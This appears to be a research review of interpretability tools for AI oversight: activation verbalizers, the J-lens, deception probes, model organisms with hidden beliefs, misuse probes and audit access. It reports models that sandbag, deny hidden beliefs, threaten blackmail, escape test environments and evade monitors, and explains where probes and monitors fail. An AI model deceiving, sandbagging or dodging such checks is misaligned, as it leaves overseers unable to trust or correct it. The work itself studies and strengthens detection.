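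The verbalizer in this experiment started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the implanted knowledge. Some descriptions named the fictitious study. They may have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activation, which is the error that Li and colleagues identified. This matters less for an audit, because any knowledge in the verbalizer's starting weights is also in the target. But it makes a description of a particular response weak evidence that the target's activations contained information about reward models when it wrote that response.

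### Confidence and blind spots

An auditor who cannot check an answer will want to know how far to trust it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of measuring that confidence in the secret-word game, using four oracles and 6,000 trials per method. The table gives the range across the four oracles, and the AUROCs measure how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

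| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Relative probabilities of 20 listed words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle wrote "100" on essentially every trial, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Scoring a list of candidates also produced more correct answers than letting the oracle write freely, which often yielded uninformative words such as "secret" or "password". But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list and would have to rely on the answer's probability or on agreement among samples. Torrielli and colleagues also cite tests by Jakkli and colleagues on safety tasks, in which about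 half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse, although it sounds like a sensible way to improve it. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on activations from those copies. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy that hid a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy that hid the same word.

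A probe could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. Undoing part of their training in the middle layers, especially layers 18 to 23, raised the word's probability again. The oracles probably learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present in every training example but rarely helped answer the question. The 35% figure comes from copies that trained only on the word game and gave helpful hints. The differences were smaller for copies that had learned to refuse, and the study covers only one base model.

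### What probes find and verbalizers leave out

Denamganaï tested whether descriptions help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that differ in one or two claims. The score is the improvement over a reader given unrelated evidence, as a share of the largest improvement possible. For example, if unrelated evidence gives an AUROC of 0.60 and the description raises it to 0.65, the score is 0.05 out of a possible 0.40, or 12.5%. A language model given the autoencoders' descriptions scored 12% on Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% on Gemma-3-12B. The same model scored 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, which again suggests that they preserve the subject and lose the details.

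For facts like these, an overseer could read the conversation. Denamganaï therefore also tested something the conversation does not reveal, whether a hint caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint established whether it had. A linear probe found this information in both models' activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could recover little of the information from them. Answers from an activation oracle also revealed less than the probe did. If a description doesn't mention an influence on the model's answer, that is therefore poor evidence that the influence was absent.

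Dingeto measured a similar gap in small artificial models, where the correct description of every activation was known. In one setting, probes decoded certain facts 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

### Reading words the model is ready to use

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a readout that does not need a second language model. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a ranked list of single tokens that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) defines it with a matrix for each layer $\ell$:

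$$J_\ell = \underset{s \ge t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at token $t$ would change the activation in the last layer, $L$, at the same token or a later one, $s$. The average covers such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts, which removes effects that are specific to one context. The readout for an activation $h_\ell$ is then

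$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into logits. The older logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats a middle layer as if it were the last.

A readout that uses a fixed matrix to produce a list of words can't fabricate a historical source, but it leaves researchers more to interpret than a written description does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "fake" appeared in the readout when Claude read manipulated search results, when it read the blackmail scenario, and when a model trained to sabotage code began to respond. Anthropic interprets the word differently in each case.

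Editing the activation can help test an interpretation. When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the readout included "spider", and replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. In the blackmail scenario, removing directions such as "fake" and "fictional" made Claude Sonnet 4.5 threaten blackmail some of the time, which it had never done before. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on suspecting a test, though removing these directions could also have affected how it understood the story.

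The J-lens paper describes the method as approximate and incomplete. The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. It also misses information the model uses without being ready to put it into words. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said the language was French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

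*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) compared the J-lens with probes on models reasoning about how to move through a grid. The direction that the lens ranked highest matched the model's next move 27% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33% for Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 25% for guessing. At the same layers, linear probes reached 80% and 50% on the tokens where the lens gave the most probability to words about direction. The probes did better on those tokens than on random ones, so the lens helped to locate the information even though it did not reliably show which way the model was about to move.

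## Lie detectors tested on models whose beliefs are known

Researchers could grade verbalizers on the secret-word game because they knew which word they had trained each model to hide. Lie detectors are harder to grade because a lie, in this research, usually means a statement the model believes to be false, so the correct label depends on what the model believed when it answered. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. Training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to answer "green" as a reflex.

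To label an answer as a lie, researchers need evidence that the model believes otherwise, and collecting that evidence is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has already exposed in at least one setting. This excludes the lies an overseer would most like to catch, which are those that no current method can expose.

### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

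*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that many published test cases may involve no intent to deceive. It compares these cases with deception in animals and people. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes, which is closer to what overseers fear from an advanced AI. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum than the poker player.

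Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned more reward for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or training may just have given it a habit of describing applicants of some nationalities harshly. A researcher could try to tell which by changing what the model believes about the monitor and checking whether its summaries change.

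Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label this reply as dishonest. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, though the question itself may have prompted it to consider who wrote them.

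A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise, so it may have sincerely believed the false claim. After the MASK prompts, however, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always got it to give its real identity again.

Researchers can use a model's written reasoning to label which of its statements are lies, but they will miss every lie that the reasoning doesn't mention, and a detector could pass the test just by recognising talk of deception. They can also train a false belief into a model and test the detector against it, but they still have to check that the model holds the belief, using the same methods they would use for any other belief.

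### The deception probe and its cut-off

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built a detector that several later studies use for comparison. They paired true scientific statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and trained a logistic regression probe on activations from one layer to distinguish the two conditions. The probe scores a new response by averaging its scores for each token. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a cut-off that flagged 1% of honest ones.

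Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The original researchers had meant to average the scores within each ordinary response and set a cut-off that 1% of those averages exceeded, but the code set a cut-off that 1% of individual token scores exceeded.

The two cut-offs can differ because long responses contribute more tokens. Suppose that of 100 ordinary responses, 95 have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and five have 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.9. A cut-off just above 0.1 flags only 25 of the 19,025 tokens, or about 0.1%, but it flags 5% of the responses, five times the intended 1%.

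When the cut-off was set as intended, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses on a role-playing test, down from 96%. The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROC, because it changes the cut-off and not the scores. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the cut-off was unstable, and that small changes such as reading a different layer could greatly alter how many lies the probe caught.

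### Seven kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) tested detectors more broadly with *Liars' Bench*, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. They took a model's belief to be what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie. The lies fall into seven datasets:

- **Instructed deception.** The prompt tells the model to deceive.
- **Convincing game.** The model lies in a game of persuasion.
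- **Insider trading.** The model plays a trading bot and hides from its boss that it used a forbidden tip.
- **Harm pressure, choice.** The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question.
- **Harm pressure, knowledge.** The model denies knowing the answer to such a question.
- **Gender Secret.** A fine-tuned model acts on a belief about the user's gender but denies having it.
- **Soft Trigger.** A fine-tuned model answers falsely when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase.

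On most of these datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions did little better than guessing when the cut-off was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Denials of knowledge were the hardest to detect. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report that the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials, meaning it usually ranked honest answers above lies. A similar probe they trained on the model's middle layer had an AUROC of 0.936 but still detected none of the 139 lies at the same cut-off. The best detector overall, a language model that read the transcripts, could not detect these denials either, and only a probe trained on the benchmark itself could.

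Even a high AUROC on this dataset is weak evidence of lie detection. Of the 139 lies, 125 denied knowledge, while most honest answers claimed to know. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals check the hazardous questions, and its results suggest that about a third may have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. For Llama's answers to the multiple-choice version, the checking model disagreed with the answer key for 13% of those labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A model can also answer wrongly without trying to deceive anyone. In an early version of this test, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter but then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan.

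### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

Cooney and colleagues also examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many of the models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which reports unreliably on its own behaviour. Without that training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

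They therefore trained 13 model organisms, using two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters and seven hidden behaviours. One organism invents citations when answering questions about AI safety, one deliberately does badly at maths in English, and two assume the user is a woman or a man. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a prompt that described it and told the model to think about it explicitly but deny it when asked. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model tidy them up, and trained the organism on them without the prompt.

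When asked to translate a sentence into French, the model that takes its user to be a woman reasoned that it should use feminine endings, and did. When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was a woman, but denied knowing in its answer. The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

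The researchers had trained the organisms on written reasoning, so that reasoning might be just another learned behaviour. To check, they tested the gender and maths organisms on new kinds of task in which the belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is good evidence that the beliefs extend beyond the training examples, though the researchers did not test the other behaviours this way.

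### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **Reasoning judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the transcript, including the written reasoning, and rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is that the model lied.
- **Instruction probe.** This is the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, retrained for each model.
- **Did-you-lie probe.** The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activation at its "yes" or "no". They train the probe on honest answers, lies that the model then admits and lies that it maintains.
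- **Unrelated questions.** After the answer, the researchers ask 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly the model prefers "yes" or "no" to each.

The researchers first tested the detectors on prompted lies, using about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. Each prompt told the model either to be honest or to lie, and the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

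Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. These models lied because a prompt told them to, so the result does not show that more capable models would be worse at hiding lies of their own. Some of the prompts involved role-play, so a few of the "lies" may have been sincere.

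The three detectors that do not read the written reasoning did much worse on lies by the trained organisms than on prompted lies by the original Qwen models. The table gives median balanced accuracy and the corresponding AUROC for both.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
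| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall comes from badly placed cut-offs. The instruction probe ranked the organisms' answers as well as the did-you-lie probe, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. The researchers had set its cut-off using answers to ordinary requests, and that cut-off did not suit these denials.

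To test whether fine-tuning or the kind of lie had lowered the scores, the researchers put the gender instructions back into the prompt of a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. The instruction probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so they fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the gender organisms.

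The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, but the test favored it. The judge read the organisms' reasoning, and the researchers had already removed every response whose reasoning did not show the hidden belief. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers, the judge scored only 0.53.

A judge can also score well without learning anything about a model's beliefs. EleutherAI took part in a lie-detection competition in July 2026, where the organisers' baseline probes were mostly near chance on the harder of two validation sets. EleutherAI's text-only method had a smaller model answer the question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then check the claims in that reply. This reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 over both sets, and adding information from the suspect's internals raised it only to 0.945. EleutherAI instructed this judge to treat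 any confident false claim as deceptive, so the method would also flag honest mistakes. It would be less useful against a model that knows more than the judge.

### A weak hope and a strong hope

How much these failures matter depends on what a lie detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two standards. Under one, the weak hope, a detector is one of several auditing tools, and it can be useful even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. It is also easier to test, because researchers only need a model that demonstrably pursues a hidden goal and don't have to prove what the model believes.

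The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that it does not believe it has a certain goal. A safety argument could then rely on that claim. The case for aiming this high is that a model may need to be aware of its goal to pursue a complicated plan over many conversations without getting caught. If an overseer saw one dangerous action, evidence that the model also held such a goal would suggest that a repeat was more likely than if the action were a mistake.

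Even a perfect lie detector would miss a model's harmful goal if the model weren't aware enough of it to report it honestly. Anthropic adds that a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach but the weak hope is still plausible. The models they tested may be easier to catch than a model with the goal of avoiding detection, because the researchers did not train them against the detectors.

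### The same denial from two personas

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later got much better results on some of the same organisms in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a lie. Most of the lies contradict something stated earlier in the conversation, so the labels depend little on what a particular model believes. Their main probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange.

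On the seven organisms built on the newer Qwen model, its median AUROC was 0.94, while the did-you-lie probe had scored 0.75 in the original study. The input in this comparison included the written reasoning, and the researchers again kept only lies that showed up in the reasoning. When they removed the reasoning and added an eighth organism, the median was still 0.91. However, the probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies when the cut-off was set to flag at most 2% of honest answers.

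The probe also did not clearly improve on asking the model. The researchers appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities for answers admitting and denying the lie. This also gave a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught 39% of the lies. Much of what the probe detected was therefore already in the output probabilities, as with the logit margin in earlier sections.

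The eighth organism tests whether a detector can tell a false denial from an identical true one. When its prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers people who ask about graphics chips towards Bird Labs, an invented cloud company, and denies doing so. When one line of the prompt is changed to mark the user as a free customer, the model has no such goal and its denial is true. The probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials and 2% of the free ones. An auditor who tested only the free version would get an honest denial from a model that promotes Bird Labs to other customers.

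Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. Von Klinski and colleagues instead judge whether a statement is a lie by what the default assistant believes, so whether the same probe passes could depend on which definition of lying is used.

Researchers can also excuse a probe's failures by saying that a model's beliefs depend on context. The new probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the maths organism, and the researchers suggest that the organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation contains no maths. When they added an earlier turn in which the organism had answered a maths question badly, the AUROC rose to 0.93. But all the lies in that test followed an example of the hidden behaviour, while the honest denials followed questions from other subjects, so the probe may partly have detected the earlier bad answer.

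### Separating what a model knows from the role it plays

Al Zami and colleagues tried to measure knowledge and persona separately. For persona, they had models play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. For knowledge, they asked 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places. They wrote the same denial after every question and took the difference

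$$v_{\text{know}} = \bar h_{\text{known}} - \bar h_{\text{unknowable}}$$

where each $\bar h$ is an average activation over the denial. The wording was identical, so it could not account for the difference, though the questions themselves still differed.

The persona directions' scores often depended on the wording of a reply. One direction, built from characters who deny what they know, flagged 88% of Llama's false denials of knowledge and 95% of its honest ones. The table therefore compares lies with honest denials that have the same wording. It gives AUROCs and the level that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. Gemma's lies and honest denials shared only their opening sentence, and there were just 34 lies.

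| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction did clearly better than random directions on two models and slightly better on a third. But in those tests, the lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, so the direction may have detected something about the questions. The Gender Secret models are another test, because their lies and honest answers are both denials. On the Llama version, the knowledge direction scored 0.861, only slightly above the 0.824 for random directions. It scored 0.440 on the Mistral version.

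On all four models, the sum of the two directions separated lies from honest answers better on average than an instruction probe at the same layer, though both were near chance on Qwen. When the researchers set the cut-off to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

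## What oversight can rest on these readings

AI companies already monitor their models by reading activations, although no detector described so far could support a confident claim about what a model believes. They can do this because most uses require much weaker evidence. A detector that is usually wrong can still help a person choose which conversations to read. Blocking a model's action based on a reading requires stronger evidence, and declaring a model free of some belief or goal requires even stronger evidence.

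### Where companies use the tools now

The best-documented use is catching people who misuse a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in its public Gemini products. A second language model could check every prompt instead, but using one as capable as Gemini might double the cost. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it uses activations that Gemini has to compute anyway.

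Anthropic developed a similar system for Claude Sonnet 4. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe reads activations from all layers and selects exchanges for closer review. A small separate language model then scores those exchanges, and the system averages its score with the probe's. The combination used less compute and was harder to evade.

These probes have an easier task than lie detectors because security experts can label a prompt as an attack by reading it, without establishing what the model believed. A probe that responds to something merely correlated with attacks is still useful as long as the correlation holds in real traffic.

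Companies also use activations to look for misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Some of Anthropic's production monitors rely on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's researchers also use interpretability after an incident to work out what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

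Auditors also use these readings before a model's release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the findings with independent methods.

### A misuse probe on long prompts

Even with reliable labels, a probe can fail when real prompts differ from its training data. The plain linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested averages its scores across all tokens. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt is harmless code except for 100 tokens that request an attack. If the attack tokens score 5 and the others −1, the average is −0.9993, far below a cut-off of zero, so the probe misses the request.

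Taking the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution but gives a harmless prompt of the same length 900,000 chances to set off a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging the scores within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. The table gives error rates in percent. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompts.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories |
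|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| Probe using the highest window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |

Tests on short prompts did not indicate that the plain probe would miss almost every long attack. The window probe largely solved that problem without any long prompts in its training data, but it still missed 42.5% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

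They chose each probe's cut-off by minimising a weighted average of its error rates $e_i$ on several datasets:

$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ was 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Attacks are very rare, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many more people than there are attackers. With these weights, the combined error can look acceptable even when one kind of attack gets through almost every time. The plain linear probe's combined error on the test data was only 6.2%.

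A probe can leave some cases to another model. Kramár and colleagues also tried using two cut-offs on the probe's score. They allowed prompts below the lower one through, treated prompts above the upper one as attacks, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the rest. When Gemini judged 8% of prompts, the error was lower than with either the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty was wide enough that this ordering could be wrong.

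### Rare lies and false alarms

Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses and 100 of them are lies. A detector catches 73% of the lies, as the corrected deception probe did on a role-playing test, and wrongly flags 1% of the honest responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| Honest responses | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,072 | 98,928 | 100,000 |

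Only 73 of the 1,072 alarms, or 6.8%, are real. In general, if a share $p$ of responses are lies, the detector catches a share $s$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest responses, then

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

When lies are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate, $f$. Catching every lie would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 42%.

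This detector is quite good for choosing which responses a person should review. The 1,072 responses it flagged contain 73 lies, whereas the same number chosen at random would contain about one on average. It doesn't matter much here if the detector responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying, which is the weak hope for lie detectors. But the reviewer needs some way to recognise a lie, such as records of what the model did, or the extra lies will go unnoticed.

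Blocking is harder to justify, since the same detector would stop almost 14 honest responses for every lie it stopped. For half its alarms to be correct while it still caught 73% of the lies, it could wrongly flag only about one honest response in 1,370. The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm blocking does. Pausing an AI agent until a person approves its next step does less harm than refusing a customer, so weaker evidence can justify it.

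The systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. A company also has to measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic. Blocking an attempt gives the attacker a signal to try again. If each attempt independently had a 73% chance of being caught, an attacker who made five attempts would have a 79% chance of getting at least one through.

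### When no alarm goes off

In the example above, 27 of the 98,928 unflagged responses are lies, or about one in 3,700. That rate is low mostly because the example assumes that only one response in 1,000 was a lie to begin with, and the detector reduced that rate by less than a factor of four.

An auditor who wants to declare a model free of a hidden goal has a worse problem. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that the model has such a goal. The detector would raise an alarm with probability $s$ if the goal existed and $f$ if it did not. When no alarm goes off, the remaining probability of a goal is

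$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-s)}{0.2\,(1-s) + 0.8\,(1-f)}$$

With $f$ at 1% and $s$ at 73%, the suspicion falls from 20% to 6.4%. If the detector catches only 10% of goals like this one, the suspicion falls only to 18.5%, so the auditor learns almost nothing from the test. Getting it below 5%, the level of confidence in the strong hope for lie detectors, would take an $s$ of about 79%. Researchers can measure $s$ only on goals that were planted or already discovered, but the auditor is worried about a goal nobody has seen.

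Repeating the test may not help either. If a probe reads a direction unrelated to the goal, 10,000 responses that don't trigger it are no better evidence than one. The model may also be unaware of the goal or, like the Bird Labs model, may have it only in conversations the auditor did not try.

An alarm gives an investigator something to check. They can read the transcript, change the prompt and run the model again, or search the training data, as Anthropic's researchers did when Claude answered English questions in Russian. Their conclusion can then rest on that evidence instead of the detector's reading. Without an alarm, the conclusion that nothing is wrong depends entirely on how well the detector works on untested cases.

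### What access adds to an audit

Outside auditors often can't run these tools because companies resist giving them access to a model's internals. When OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could not query the main model involved.

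Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give this account in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and measure what more access would add. They trained small neural networks to carry out simulated audits, varying the networks' size, the number of training examples and how far into the model the networks could see. For lie detection, they used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and the instructed lies from *Liars' Bench*. The lowest level of access was the text of the reply. Higher levels added a summary of its token probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time from the output inwards.

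The first hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. With 3,000 examples, the AUROC was 0.90 without hidden layers and 0.98 with one. With one hidden layer and only 100 examples, it was 0.92. Making the auditor's network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 examples. An auditor looking for a familiar kind of lie could therefore ask for just one hidden layer, near the output, with little loss in AUROC.

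These figures probably exaggerate the value of internals, because the text-only network received compressed word counts, which preserve little of an argument. A capable language model reading the same replies might have done better. The value of internals also varied between models. Text alone already gave an AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma, but only 0.78 on Mistral.

More access helped much less with unfamiliar lies. With full access and all the training examples, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie the network had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. When models deliberately chose wrong answers to hazardous questions, the AUROC fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Scores on this kind of lie were highest when the network was given token probabilities but no hidden layers. When it was given hidden layers, more training examples slightly lowered its average score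 on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the network was learning features specific to the training lies, which may include traces of the instruction to deceive. An auditor searching for an unknown hidden goal has much the same problem of detecting something the network wasn't trained on.

Other audits need different resources. To measure whether a classifier treats two groups $A=0$ and $A=1$ equally, Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between its average predictions $f(x)$:

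$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A=0]\,\right|$$

If a classifier approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. An auditor can calculate this gap from the outputs alone, so the main limit is how many outputs they can collect. With a large enough network, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

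In a third task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The final prediction alone was useless, with an AUROC of 0.50. The raw score behind the prediction helped, as did every hidden layer except the middle one. The layer closest to the input probably retained details of the real query.

The fairness and manipulation tests used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so their exact figures are unlikely to hold for large models. A more reliable conclusion is that giving every auditor the same access would provide some with model internals they hardly need and leave others with too few queries.

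### Readings go out of date

An audit applies to the version of the model that the auditor tested. Developers keep training their models, which can change the activations that a probe depends on. Suppose lies have an average activation of (2, 0) and honest answers (−2, 0), and a probe flags any answer whose first number is above zero. Further training could affect it in at least two ways:

| | Average lie | Average honest answer | Result with the old probe |
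|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | Separates them |
| Both groups shift | (5, 0) | (1, 0) | Flags nearly everything |
| The difference moves to the second number | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | Cannot separate them |

In the second row, the probe still ranks the answers correctly and only needs a new cut-off. The developer would soon notice the surge in alarms and could set the new cut-off using ordinary responses. In the third row, a new probe could separate lies from honest answers, but training one requires new labelled lies from the changed model. This failure is also easier to miss, because the number of alarms may stay normal.

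Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2026 that a model's activations can drift during reinforcement learning and make an older deception probe inaccurate, even when the training never targeted the probe. Training a model against a reading, for example by penalising the model whenever a probe flags a behaviour, can also make the reading unreliable, because the model may learn to avoid being flagged without giving up the behaviour.

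A developer who relies on a probe has to test it again after each substantial round of training, using cases where the right answer is known. For a lie detector, old transcripts are not enough, because the new model may believe a statement that the old model knew was false.

### Amodei and Nanda on relying on interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prominent case for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites it as an example of the view that such research is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. As Nanda sets out the argument, a sufficiently capable deceptive model could tell people whatever they wanted to hear and behave perfectly in every test, but faking its internal processing seems much harder, so overseers need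 to look inside the model.

Instead of reading activations, overseers can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developments in 2026 suggest that this written reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight, which makes reading activations more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If this continues, overseers who rely on text alone will miss more.

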